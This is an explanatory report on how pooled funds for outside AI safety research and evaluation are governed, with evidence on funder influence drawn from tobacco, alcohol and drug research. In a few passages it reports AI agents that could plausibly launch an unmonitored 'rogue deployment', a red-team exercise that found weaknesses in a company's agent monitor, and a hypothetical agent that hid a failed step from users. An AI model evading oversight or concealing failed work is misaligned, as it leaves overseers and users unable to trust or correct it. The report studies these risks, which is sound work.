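# Governing shared external funding for AI safety research and evaluation

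## What a shared fund for outside AI safety work is

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of it happens inside the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Universities, nonprofits, small firms and government institutes do external AI safety research. These groups need money for salaries, and many also need computing power and access to models that only the companies hold. A pooled fund is one way to meet these needs. Several donors combine money or other resources, and an administrator, which runs the fund day to day, distributes them under one set of rules.

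The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* includes two goals that illustrate the research. One is to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and the other is to design systems that do not attempt them. The institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, runs a fund called the Alignment Project ("alignment" means getting AI systems to act as people intend).

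Third-party evaluation is closer to inspection. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or examines its safety practices, and the company being examined is the auditee. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit, is a prominent example. For a report in the first half of 2026, its staff got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished facts about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they concluded that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. In October 2026 METR published the results of another exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood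 Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

An AI company could do all of this itself, with better access than any outsider, but the usual objection is about its incentives. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR favors independent assessment because the companies have incentives to develop ever more capable systems. The companies tend to give a different reason. When OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project in February 2026, its vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, called for "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches", according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. People who trained a model will probably test it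 with the same assumptions they used to train it. A donor's praise for its own donation is weak evidence, but this argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

Some problems also arise from interactions between different companies' systems. Agents from many developers will soon meet and trade with one another online, and Google DeepMind argued in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) that no single laboratory can make this population of agents safe.

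### Why donors pool

Judging proposals takes a lot of expert time, and donors who pool their money need to do it only once. The AI Safety Fund, which four AI companies and several philanthropic donors have paid into since 2023, made 11 grants in its second round from over 100 proposals, according to the *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies founded. If three experts each spent half a day on each of 100 proposals, the review would take 150 working days. Four donors running separate calls for the same applicants would need 600 working days, and every applicant would have to write four proposals instead of one.

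Pooling also makes larger grants easier. A donor with $2.5 million to give will hesitate to put $1 million of it into one project. For a pool of four such donors, the same grant is a tenth of the budget.

Free-riding is another problem. Once a safety finding is public, every developer can use it, including those that paid nothing. Suppose a study costs $1 million and is worth $400,000 to each of four companies. None of them will fund it alone, although together they value it at $1.6 million. If all four split the bill, each pays $250,000 and comes out $150,000 ahead. But a company that stays out gains the full $400,000, while the other three pay about $333,000 each. If a second company leaves, the remaining two would have to pay $500,000 each, which is more than the study is worth to them, so it doesn't happen. A pool helps because each donor can make its gift conditional on the others' gifts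 and can see who has paid, but only a levy, a compulsory charge on an industry, removes the temptation to stay out.

*Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's $10 million call for research on multi-agent safety, screens for gaps of this kind. One of its selection criteria is a clear failure of markets, coordination or incentives that makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem.

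The last reason is to limit each donor's influence. METR's *Why donate?* ties the independence of the organisation's evaluations to having a wide range of independent donors. A group that gets a tenth of its budget from each of ten donors risks only that tenth if it angers one of them. But this works only to the extent that the donors want different things. If all ten sell AI models, they can favour the same things without discussing it, and there is still a risk of capture, in which a programme's questions, methods or published findings shift towards its funders' interests.

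Pooling also has a drawback, because donors bring their own conditions. The AI Security Institute told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that some of the project's funders may also score applications by their own methods. In the multi-agent call, whichever funder pays for a project may add limits to that award, and Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, caps overheads at 10% for the projects it funds. Both arrangements are looser than a single fund with one set of rules.

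### From gift to published result

An imaginary $10 million fund receives $4 million from an AI company, $3 million from a government and $2 million from a foundation, all in cash. A cloud provider adds $1 million in compute credits, which are vouchers for its own computing services. People can steer this fund at six points: the terms of the gift, the call for proposals, selection, computing power and access, publication, and renewal.

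The donors first set the terms of the gift. The company and the government attach no condition beyond the fund's general purpose. The foundation earmarks its $2 million for cybersecurity, which means the administrator must spend it on that topic. A fifth of the fund is therefore committed to one topic before anyone has written a call for proposals. The donors also agree on a board with three seats for themselves and three for outside researchers.

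Real gifts vary in the same way. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists three 2026 gifts from Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, on its *Funders* page: $22.7 million for general support, $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres and $600,000 for computing. The first is unrestricted, meaning Epoch AI may spend it on any part of its work. The other two are earmarked.

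Next the board writes the call for proposals. This step is agenda setting, in which the board chooses which questions the fund will pay to have studied, before it has any proposals to judge. The board picks cybersecurity and the reliability of AI agents. Researchers who work on anything else do not apply, so the rejected proposals will not show which topics the call left out. A call can also steer methods. The *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, excluded projects that are primarily research and gave priority to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, over closed commercial ones.

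In the imaginary fund, 120 teams apply for an average of $600,000 each, or $72 million in all. The administrator keeps $600,000 of the cash for running costs, which leaves $8.4 million, enough for 14 grants. A panel of outside reviewers handles selection, which means choosing the 14 teams to fund. One grant goes to a university team that wants to know whether AI agents hide failed work from their users. Some funds split selection among more groups. The AI Security Institute planned for its own researchers to screen short applications and then help shortlisted teams improve their proposals, typically over three weeks. A separate panel would then assess the improved proposals, and a board would decide.

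The team now needs computing power and a model to test. The credits cover the computing, as long as the experiments run on that provider's machines. The team wants to study the newest agent from the company that gave $4 million, but so far only the company's staff can use it. The company may grant access, refuse, or offer last year's model, and its decision determines what the team can find out. A larger grant would not help the team get access. Outside groups often depend on companies for these resources. The Alignment Project offers its researchers cloud computing and credits for using AI models, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. METR has received both model access and tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models, from companies it works with.

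In this case the company says yes. Ten months into the project, the team finds that the agent concealed a failed step in one task out of twelve. A grant agreement might let the team publish at once, give the company 30 days to point out errors and repair security holes, or require the company's consent. A short delay gives the company time to repair those holes before attackers can read about them. Requiring consent, however, allows a donor to suppress a result. The agreement in this imaginary example allows 30 days, and the team corrects one detail and publishes the paper. Applicants to the Alignment Project knew less in advance about their freedom to publish, because the AI Security Institute told them it would decide any limits case by case, depending on the source of the money and the type of project. It did specify that researchers keep the intellectual property and that the project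 gets a free worldwide licence to use it.

The sixth point is renewal. The team planned for two years, but the administrator pays one year at a time, and the second payment comes up just after the awkward paper. Schmidt Sciences, which handles the operations of the multi-agent call, funds long projects this way, through a series of one-year gifts with no assurance of the next. This lets a funder stop paying for a stalled project, but a team writing up an unwelcome finding knows who will decide on its salaries. Humanity AI offers grants of up to three years and pays at the start where feasible, which avoids that pressure but gives up some of the ability to stop funding stalled projects.

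Donors also decide whether to renew whole funds. In February 2026 the UK government announced that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. The AI Security Institute has since written that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### Who holds the six points

Under donor control, donors set the agenda through the call for proposals, select the grants, or both. They also control the terms of the gift, as voluntary donors always do to some degree because they can decline to give. Under multi-stakeholder control, donors share formal power over these decisions with others, such as governments, researchers and affected groups. A committee that can only advise does not have formal power, because the decision stays with whoever had it before. In recipient-led funding, those who do the work set its direction, either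 alone, as when a laboratory has an unrestricted grant, or collectively, as when researchers divide a common budget among themselves.

Most funds will be mixtures, with different parties controlling different decisions. In the imaginary fund, the donors fixed the terms of the gift, a mixed board wrote the call for proposals and decided on renewal, and outside reviewers selected the grants. The company alone decided about access to its model, and the team decided about publication after 30 days. Calling the whole fund "multi-stakeholder" would accurately describe how the call was written but would be misleading about access. Roles also overlap. A government that pays into a fund is a donor, whatever else it represents, and the British government both pays into the Alignment Project and administers it.

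The number of points a party holds doesn't fully measure its power, because blocking a project is much easier than getting one through. A project needs consent at every point to reach a published result, so one refusal can end it. The board might leave the topic out of the call, the company might withhold the model, or nobody might pay for the second year. A company that controls only access to its own models can therefore keep a fund away from many questions about them, even if independent people hold the other five points. It has far less power to push a favourite topic, because the board would have to include the topic in the call and the reviewers would have to support it.

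### The funds in late 2026

The four funds below differ in size, in who pays and in who runs them. The Meridian Institute first ran the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum took over in 2025, after Meridian announced that it was closing, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Alignment Project has grown from £15 million in August 2025 to over £27 million, and the AI Security Institute now lists 16 backers for it, including itself.

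| Fund | Size | Donors | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic donors | Frontier Model Forum |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million, for over 60 projects | 16 governmental, corporate and philanthropic backers | AI Security Institute |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years, only part of it pooled | Ten American foundations | Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors |
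| Multi-agent safety call | Up to $10 million | Google DeepMind, Google.org, Schmidt Sciences, Cooperative AI Foundation, and ARIA (a British government research agency) | Schmidt Sciences |

Humanity AI's $500 million is not comparable with the other figures because it combines a pooled fund with grants that each foundation makes from its own budget. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* does not give the split. The first pooled grants came to just over $18 million, under 4% of the total, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). That included $10 million set aside for an open call, which Humanity AI (2026) launched in September. Much of Humanity AI's money also goes to education, labour and culture, whereas the other three funds support technical research.

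The shared pools for technical work are small compared with the money that goes directly to single organisations. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, about seven times the size of the AI Safety Fund and roughly twice that of the Alignment Project. One donor's $22.7 million gift to Epoch AI is more than double the AI Safety Fund. Researchers are also in short supply. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the organisation struggles to hire enough of them, Business Standard reported.

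Schmidt Sciences supports three of the four funds in the table, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each support two. A research group that one fund turns down may well find that the next fund it applies to has some of the same donors.

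## How funders steer research, and how it shows

A donor that gives to several funds has more chances to influence a field, and it rarely needs to dictate results to do so. Its money can affect which questions researchers ask, how they design their studies, what they publish, and which subjects they avoid because they will need funding again. These four kinds of influence leave different evidence and need different rules. For example, guaranteeing researchers the freedom to publish does not help with questions that nobody was funded to study.

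Most of the evidence comes from health research, where analysts have compared thousands of studies by sponsor and lawsuits have made company files public. AI safety has nothing comparable yet. Drug trials also resemble one another much more than AI safety projects do, so the size of an effect in medicine is a poor guide to its size in AI. The mechanisms probably carry over better. The sources below are also less independent of one another than they look, because Lisa Bero, a professor of medicine and public health at the University of Colorado, co-wrote both of the large reviews and gave the workshop talk that provides much of the detail.

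### Which questions researchers ask

Alice Fabbri and colleagues searched three databases, up to September 2017, for every empirical study in any field of how corporate sponsorship affects the choice of research questions. They excluded papers that dealt only with methods or results, which left 36 articles. Nineteen analysed research topics by sponsor and found that companies favour research on things they can sell, according to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018). Seven drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, which described strategies for reshaping whole fields. The other ten reported researchers' experiences and opinions.

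This was a scoping review, which maps a literature and doesn't estimate an average effect. The 19 topic comparisons are snapshots, so they can't show whether the money drew researchers to new topics or went to people who already worked on them. That distinction is less important for judging a fund, because the same question is neglected in both cases.

Of the projects that food companies sponsored, for example, 40% looked at lack of exercise as a cause of poor health and 10% at highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. The exercise studies may all be sound, but someone who read all the sponsored research would still learn much more about exercise than about highly processed food.

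Bero described a starker case in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the record of a workshop. Five tobacco companies paid for studies through the Center for Indoor Air Research, which ran a large programme with peer review and a smaller one without. The peer-reviewed projects dealt with subjects like carpet fumes and whether office plants improve the air, and none focused on secondhand smoke. The projects without peer review did focus on secondhand smoke, and their results appeared in court cases instead of journals. Peer review could not correct this because reviewers judge only the proposals they receive.

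An outsider can look for this kind of influence by comparing a fund's grants, topic by topic, with a list of priorities drawn up beforehand by people with no stake in the findings. A rule to limit this influence would require the fund to settle its call for proposals in an open meeting, and give reasons for what the call leaves out, before donors or favoured applicants can shape it in private.

### How they design the studies

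The best-known figures on sponsorship come from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review brought together 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. For each outcome, Lundh and colleagues calculated a risk ratio, the share of industry studies with that outcome divided by the share of other studies with it.

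| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

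If 50 of every 100 other studies found a product effective, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 industry studies did. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence on effectiveness as moderate, on conclusions as low, and on harms as very low. The interval for harms is so wide that it is almost uninformative.

The review also checked for ordinary technical faults. Industry studies were no worse at randomly assigning patients to treatments or tracking them afterwards, and better at blinding, which means keeping the people involved from knowing who got which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship introduces a bias that standard checks of study quality do not detect.

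The choice of comparison may be part of the explanation. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* notes that most of the industry trials in a 2006 overview tested the drug against a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Even in a flawless trial, a drug that is no better than its rivals can beat a placebo. An AI company could get similarly reassuring results by paying an evaluator to compare its new model only with its previous one.

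Sponsors often have the chance to make such choices. At the workshop, Bero cited a study of 200 industry-funded trials, which found that sponsors were involved in the design of 92% of the trials, the data analysis of 73% and the reporting of 87%.

A reader who knows the field can see signs of a funder's influence in the paper itself, such as a weak comparison, a test too short to detect the harm in question, or a conclusion that claims more than the results support. A grant agreement can give researchers the final say on design and analysis and require them to register their plan publicly before collecting data. The published paper should also describe the sponsor's role in the study as well as its funding. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* recommended this to journals after examining the industry's part in a study of secondhand smoke.

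### What they publish

Bero and her colleagues used a company's internal files to count unpublished studies, which is rarely possible. Of 19 industry-sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain, seven were never published. In some of the published papers, a different outcome with a statistically significant result had replaced the main outcome that the researchers had specified in advance.

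Withholding even a few studies can noticeably skew the published results. Suppose a company pays for 20 well-run studies of a product, half of them favourable, and withholds four of the unfavourable ones. Readers then see ten favourable results out of 16, or 62.5%, when the true share is 50%. The published share is 1.25 times the true one, almost the same as Cochrane's figure for effectiveness, yet every published paper would pass a quality check. This example shows why checking papers one at a time can miss the problem, though it doesn't prove that withholding caused the Cochrane result.

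Contracts that let sponsors limit academic authors' independence are common in medicine, according to Devji and Busse (2017), in *Cochrane in CORR*. A better contract gives researchers the right to publish whatever they find after a fixed comment period, like the 30 days in the imaginary $10 million fund, and treats the donor's silence as agreement. That right should also cover projects the donor stops early. Otherwise, a donor could keep bad interim results from being published by ending the study. Researchers have told Bero that funders propose contract changes after signing, so any amendment should be public too. In AI, disputes over publishing already threaten the independence of some evaluations, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

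Outsiders can't notice that a paper is missing unless they know the study existed. A fund can easily solve this by publicly listing every grant on the day it starts, with the question, the main outcome and the expected publication date.

Disclosing who paid is a weaker remedy. *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest*, a review of studies in biomedicine, found that disclosure policies often fail to reduce the risks and that hardly anyone has studied the alternatives. Nobody seems to have run a good test of whether the clauses described here work, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning and on past failures.

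### What they avoid

Evidence is thinnest on self-censorship, since a project nobody proposed leaves no record. In the interview studies Fabbri and colleagues collected, researchers generally knew that sponsors could influence their choice of topic, and those with industry money tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses. But their opinions on industry's proper role tended to vary with whether they had taken its money. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out another weakness of surveys, which is that people may not notice what influences them. According to *The 'snowball effect'*, a study of researchers who took alcohol industry money early in their careers, there is little research on how scientists decide whether to seek industry funding at all.

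The opinion piece *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* accuses evaluation organisations of making an assumption that suits AI companies: development may continue until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous. If evaluators do avoid harder questions about whether to build a system, they may do so because they depend on the companies, or because they sincerely think testing specific systems is the most useful thing they can do. Their published reports would look the same in both cases.

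The best available sign of a funder's influence is a change in what a group studies over time. An outsider can compare the group's work before and after a large gift, and check whether it dropped a subject shortly before a renewal. An administrator can also ask grantees, in a confidential survey, which projects they decided not to propose and why. To reduce the pressure on grantees, the funding agreement can take renewal decisions away from the donor and state at the start that the direction of the findings will not affect renewal.

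### The tobacco industry's research council

Many donors try to deal with these problems by passing their money through an intermediary. The tobacco industry also passed its money through intermediaries, for more than 40 years.

In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer mounted, the heads of the biggest US cigarette companies founded what became the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm, had convinced them that they would do better to support science than to shun it. They announced the council in 448 newspapers and promised that a panel of disinterested experts would screen research proposals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994). By 1993 the council had given out more than $223 million in grants.

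Leaked documents then revealed that lawyers for the cigarette companies had been approving council money for "special projects" without going through the panel, partly to find scientists who might testify for the industry. In 1981 the council refused ordinary funding to Henry Rothschild, a researcher at Louisiana State University. The lawyers then paid for his work on genetic and environmental factors in lung cancer, and he later testified for the industry before Congress. Rothschild told the newspaper that he thought the money came with no restrictions on his findings and that there was no quid pro quo. His account is compatible with the lawyers' purpose, because a sponsor that can choose researchers by their existing views has little need to restrict their findings.

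The panel did have some independence. In 1977 Ernest Pepples, the top lawyer at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson, wrote that he was "somewhat jarred" to learn that the council had paid for tests of tobacco smoke condensate on mice. A year later he explained that this independence was still useful to the companies, because bad results from the council would be easier to disown than those from a company's own laboratory, which could become damaging evidence in a lawsuit.

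*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), an analysis of the leaked files, concluded that scientific merit played little role in the choice of external projects. That conclusion could be too harsh on the panel, because files from company executives and lawyers may show the special projects more fully than the panel's ordinary grants. But the panel's reputation also covered the special projects, which the lawyers funded separately under the same name.

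A public list of who selected each grant would have exposed this quickly. A pooled fund needs such a list and a rule that all money carrying the fund's name goes through the same selection. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, a 1998 legal settlement dissolved the tobacco council and the Center for Indoor Air Research, and a 2006 verdict barred US tobacco companies from re-creating either.

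### The alcohol trial

The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial had much more respectable intermediaries. The $100 million experiment was meant to test whether one drink a day, compared with none, reduces heart disease and diabetes. It was supported by the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, a US government agency within the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Five alcohol producers (Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard) provided about two-thirds of the money through a charity, the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health. The NIH ended the trial in June 2018, four months after it began. By then the trial had spent $11.8 million of donations, Healio (2018) reported.

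Alcohol companies influenced the trial years before they donated to it. In *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health (MACH) Trial*, Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge studied emails from 2013 to 2015 among agency officials, the trial's researchers and alcohol executives. The trial's researchers made the first approach, to Diageo, and officials knew that the trial was very unlikely to happen without industry money. They therefore had to persuade the companies that the design was safe for them. The executives asked whether breast cancer would be one of the outcomes, whether to exclude women with a family history of it, and how the researchers would communicate negative results. One executive suggested narrowing the participants' age range.

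Outside reviewers later found that the trial had too few patients and too little time to detect cancer, and that its main outcome left out heart failure. An NIH working group wrote that the trial "could show benefits while missing harms". WRAL reported that Kenneth Mukamal, the lead investigator, had told The New York Times that he had no contact with the industry while planning the trial, although the investigation documented conference calls. He and his colleagues stood by the trial's scientific integrity.

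In its own account, NIH (2018) found no problem with the charity's agreement governing the donations. The agreement covered the transfer of money from the companies to the trial, but by the time it applied, the three parties had already discussed the trial's design for years. The charity also didn't make the donors easy to see. Its website mentioned the five companies, but the public trial registry named only the government agency as sponsor.

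The existing rules did not help much either. Federal health agencies may accept industry money but may not solicit it directly or design the research with the donor, according to Undark's *A Major Industry-Funded Alcohol Study Was Compromised*. Officials broke these rules for years, and the internal reviews came only after reporters obtained emails through freedom of information requests.

The agency may also have censored itself to some extent in this case. The working group noticed that the agency had reduced its funding for some kinds of research relevant to alcohol policy. The group attributed this to the normal evolution of a portfolio, but Mitchell and colleagues thought that explanation needed more investigation. When they wrote, NIH had still not published one of its two reviews of the affair, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the group was right.

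NIH's new rules mostly apply to the period before a gift. Staff who want to work with the charity must describe their earlier contacts with possible donors, including how often they spoke. Scientists from outside NIH may no longer help write a call for proposals, even if they attended the workshop that led to it, and officials must present each planned call in an open session. NIH also keeps the final decision on trial design and data analysis. It began keeping a central record of partnerships that any of its institutes had turned down for reasons such as reputation, so that a donor cannot take the same offer from one institute to the next. A similar record would suit AI safety funds because they share many donors.

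### Who pays for AI evaluations

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argued that large technology companies used academic funding as the tobacco industry had, to improve their image, influence research questions and find receptive academics. The paper is now mainly of historical interest because it dealt with universities and was published before most of today's third-party evaluators existed.

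The best current evidence on evaluators is *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study of 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and safety tests. The study matched every evaluation cited in the cards to the organisation behind it, and then to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations appear in different developers' cards, and some of them take money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

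The outside funding comes mainly from a small, recurring set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it is significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce. Comparison with chance is a fairly weak test, though, because few foundations specialise in AI safety and those that do will naturally appear repeatedly. The finding shows that many evaluators depend on the same donors, which makes influence possible, but it doesn't show that any donor changed a result.

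The mapping also depends on what evaluators and funders disclose. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists paid work for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including the FrontierMath benchmark, but says it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. Many organisations disclose less. Developers write the system cards, so the count misses outside evaluations that no developer chose to cite, and there are probably many. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* collected 248 third-party sources on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, where the companies' own reporting was sparse and often superficial. Finally, the count gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as weeks of expert testing.

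### Measuring concentration

A common measure of concentration is the sum of squared shares, also called the Herfindahl index. If donor *i* provides a share *sᵢ* of an organisation's income, the index is

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

With a single donor, *H* is 1. With ten equal donors, it is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. Dividing 1 by *H* gives the "effective number" of donors, which is how many equal donors would produce the same index. Squaring the shares gives large donors more weight. An organisation with one donor at 70% and six at 5% has seven donors, but its index is 0.49 + 0.015 = 0.505, so its effective number is about two.

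Pooled funds complicate the calculation. Suppose an evaluator gets 40% of its income from a pooled fund, 30% from a foundation, 20% from a government and 10% directly from AI company A. Four AI companies, A to D, contribute equally to the pooled fund.

| What counts as one donor | Shares | *H* | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever sends the payment | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| The original donor | 30%, 20%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.20 | 5.0 |
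| All AI companies together | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.38 | 2.6 |

An evaluator that wanted to look independent would report the middle row. The top row is better if the four companies decide together whether the pooled fund renews its grant, because the evaluator can then lose 40% of its income in one decision. The bottom row is right for findings that every AI company would dislike, such as evidence for stricter regulation. A fund should ask for all three, because the differences between them are informative.

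The same index can measure how concentrated research is by topic. *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure* (2026) used it to see whether Estonian research concentrated on a few capabilities or spread across eight. An administrator could calculate it each year for the topics of its grants. A rise after a new donor joins would be a reason to look more closely, but not proof that the donor steered the research, since the board might have narrowed the agenda for good reasons.

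### Good judgement or bias

Funders can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that they may simply choose good work. A drug company drops its weak drugs before the expensive trials, so honest trials of the remaining ones will tend to favour its products. The better blinding in industry trials fits this reply. The effect of sponsorship is also small or absent in some fields. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis in which industry-funded nutrition studies reported only 3.2% more positive findings than others. McCambridge and Hartwell (2014), in *Has industry funding biased studies of the protective effects of alcohol*, looked at six outcomes in long-term studies of drinkers and found signs of a funding effect only for stroke. McCambridge is a persistent critic of the alcohol industry and co-wrote the analysis of the cancelled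 trial, which makes this mostly negative result more convincing.

But good judgement in choosing promising drugs doesn't explain why conclusions in industry studies match their own results less often, or why trials go missing. Nor does it easily explain the results of studies of milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) reports that among 35 studies that tested a drink on people or in other experiments, none of the 16 with only industry funding had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19. If the seven unfavourable results had fallen at random among the 35 studies, the chance of none being in the industry-only group would have been less than 1%.

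Even if the reply is correct about each study, it may be wrong about the field as a whole. Two equally good researchers might disagree about whether monitoring can keep AI agents safe. If donors fund only the one who expects it to work, the literature will lean that way even if every paper is honest. The reply is therefore a much stronger answer to claims about study design and publication than to the claim that funders steer which questions are studied.

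Several kinds of evidence could help distinguish a funder's good judgement from bias. The cleanest test would have two evaluators examine the same model with the same access and time, one paid by the developer and the other by a pooled fund, without seeing each other's results. If the developer picks evaluators for their skill, the findings should agree apart from chance. A fund could also have independent reviewers score every proposal for quality before the donors see it, then follow the rejected proposals that find money elsewhere. If these projects are as strong as the funded ones but reach unwelcome results more often, the donors were probably choosing projects for their expected findings.

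Renewal decisions offer another test of donor influence, but a single fund will usually make too few of them. Suppose a fund has 14 completed grants of equal quality, seven with findings that the donors liked and seven with findings that they didn't, and it renews six of the first group and three of the second. This is weak evidence of influence, because if the fund had chosen the nine renewals at random, a gap at least that large in the donors' favour would appear about 13% of the time. Several funds would have to publish their renewal decisions in the same format before anyone could tell.

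## Fixing who pays, how much and for how long

A fund can take renewal decisions away from its donors, but each donor still decides whether to keep giving. That decision can be enough to let a donor with no vote steer the fund.

Suppose a fund spends $10 million a year on 25 three-year projects, and one donor with no seat on the board gives $4 million of that each year. If that donor leaves after the first year, the fund still owes its researchers $20 million but can expect only $12 million from the other donors. To cover the $8 million shortfall, the administrator has to end ten projects or cut every team's remaining budget by 40%.

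Now suppose that, before anyone has left, the board is considering a $500,000 study that this donor would dislike. Board members think funding it would make the donor ten percentage points more likely to leave. This added risk of losing $8 million is an expected loss of $800,000, so the study effectively costs $1.3 million. A board that thinks the study is worth $1 million will turn it down, even if the donor says nothing. The minutes will record an ordinary decision about priorities, with no sign of the donor's influence.

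Donors ought to be able to stop paying into a badly run fund. A sensible fund will therefore protect the promises it has already made to researchers without trying to bind donors indefinitely.

### What protection costs the donor

Staggering project starts is a partial remedy that costs donors nothing. The fund above started all 25 projects at once, which made its exposure as large as possible. If it started a third of them each year instead, it would still spend $10 million a year once it was fully running, but at the end of any year it would owe $10 million for future work instead of $20 million. About $6.7 million of that would be due in the next year and $3.3 million in the year after. If the 40% donor then left, the other donors' $6 million a year would cover all but about $700,000 of what the fund owed, as long as it started no new projects in the next year. The drawback is that the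 fund would spend only a third as much in its first year.

Each of the other remedies requires the donor to give something up. The table applies each one to the original example, assuming 5% interest on cash and an endowment that can pay out 4% a year.

| Remedy | In the example | Cost to the 40% donor | Threat that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | $12 million on the first day | About $560,000 in interest, and the ability to stop paying | Refusing the next round |
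| Binding three-year pledge | $4 million a year under contract | The ability to stop paying | Refusing the next round |
| Reserve | $8 million in the bank | $3.2 million, if donors fill the reserve in proportion | Leaving, but researchers get their money |
| Endowment | $250 million | $100 million, or 25 years of gifts at once | None over existing money |
| 20% cap on any donor's share | A gift of at most $1.5 million a year | Prominence and influence | Leaving, with a gap of $3 million |
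| Ban on earmarking | No conditions on topic or recipient | The ability to target its gift | Leaving, with the full $8 million gap |

The cap can greatly reduce what the fund receives from its largest donor. If that donor offers $4 million a year and the others together give $6 million, a 20% cap limits the largest donor to $1.5 million, and the fund has to turn away $2.5 million a year. The cap also does little to limit the combined influence of donors with the same interests. Four AI companies giving 15% each would all comply with it while providing 60% of the budget.

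A ban on earmarking limits a different kind of influence, which is donors' ability to direct how their money is used. It may also make donors more likely to leave, because without that ability they have fewer reasons to stay. Some donors may be unable to accept such a ban. For example, a government department with a cybersecurity budget may not be allowed to spend it on anything else.

A binding pledge that lasts as long as the grants is probably the best value. A donor that wants to leave can refuse to support new projects, but it has to pay its share of those the fund has already approved. A pledge that the fund can't enforce is much weaker, because the donor is most likely to break it in the situation it was meant to cover. Advance payment is even safer than a binding pledge, and the fund can earn the interest that the donor would otherwise have earned.

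Recipients can hold reserves too. GamCare, a British charity that treats gambling addiction, built up £16 million to protect its services while its funding system changed, according to SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026). Most AI safety groups are younger, and they can save only if some of their grants are unrestricted.

### Britain's gambling levy

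GamCare needed the buffer because Britain was replacing voluntary donations with a compulsory levy. Before 2025, gambling companies' licences required them to give something each year to research, prevention or treatment. But the Gambling Commission, the regulator, could not set the amount, and companies could choose which organisations to support. The four largest operators gave the vast majority of the money. The UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) concluded that many operators did not pay their fair share, and cited a perception that the industry had inappropriate influence over where the money went.

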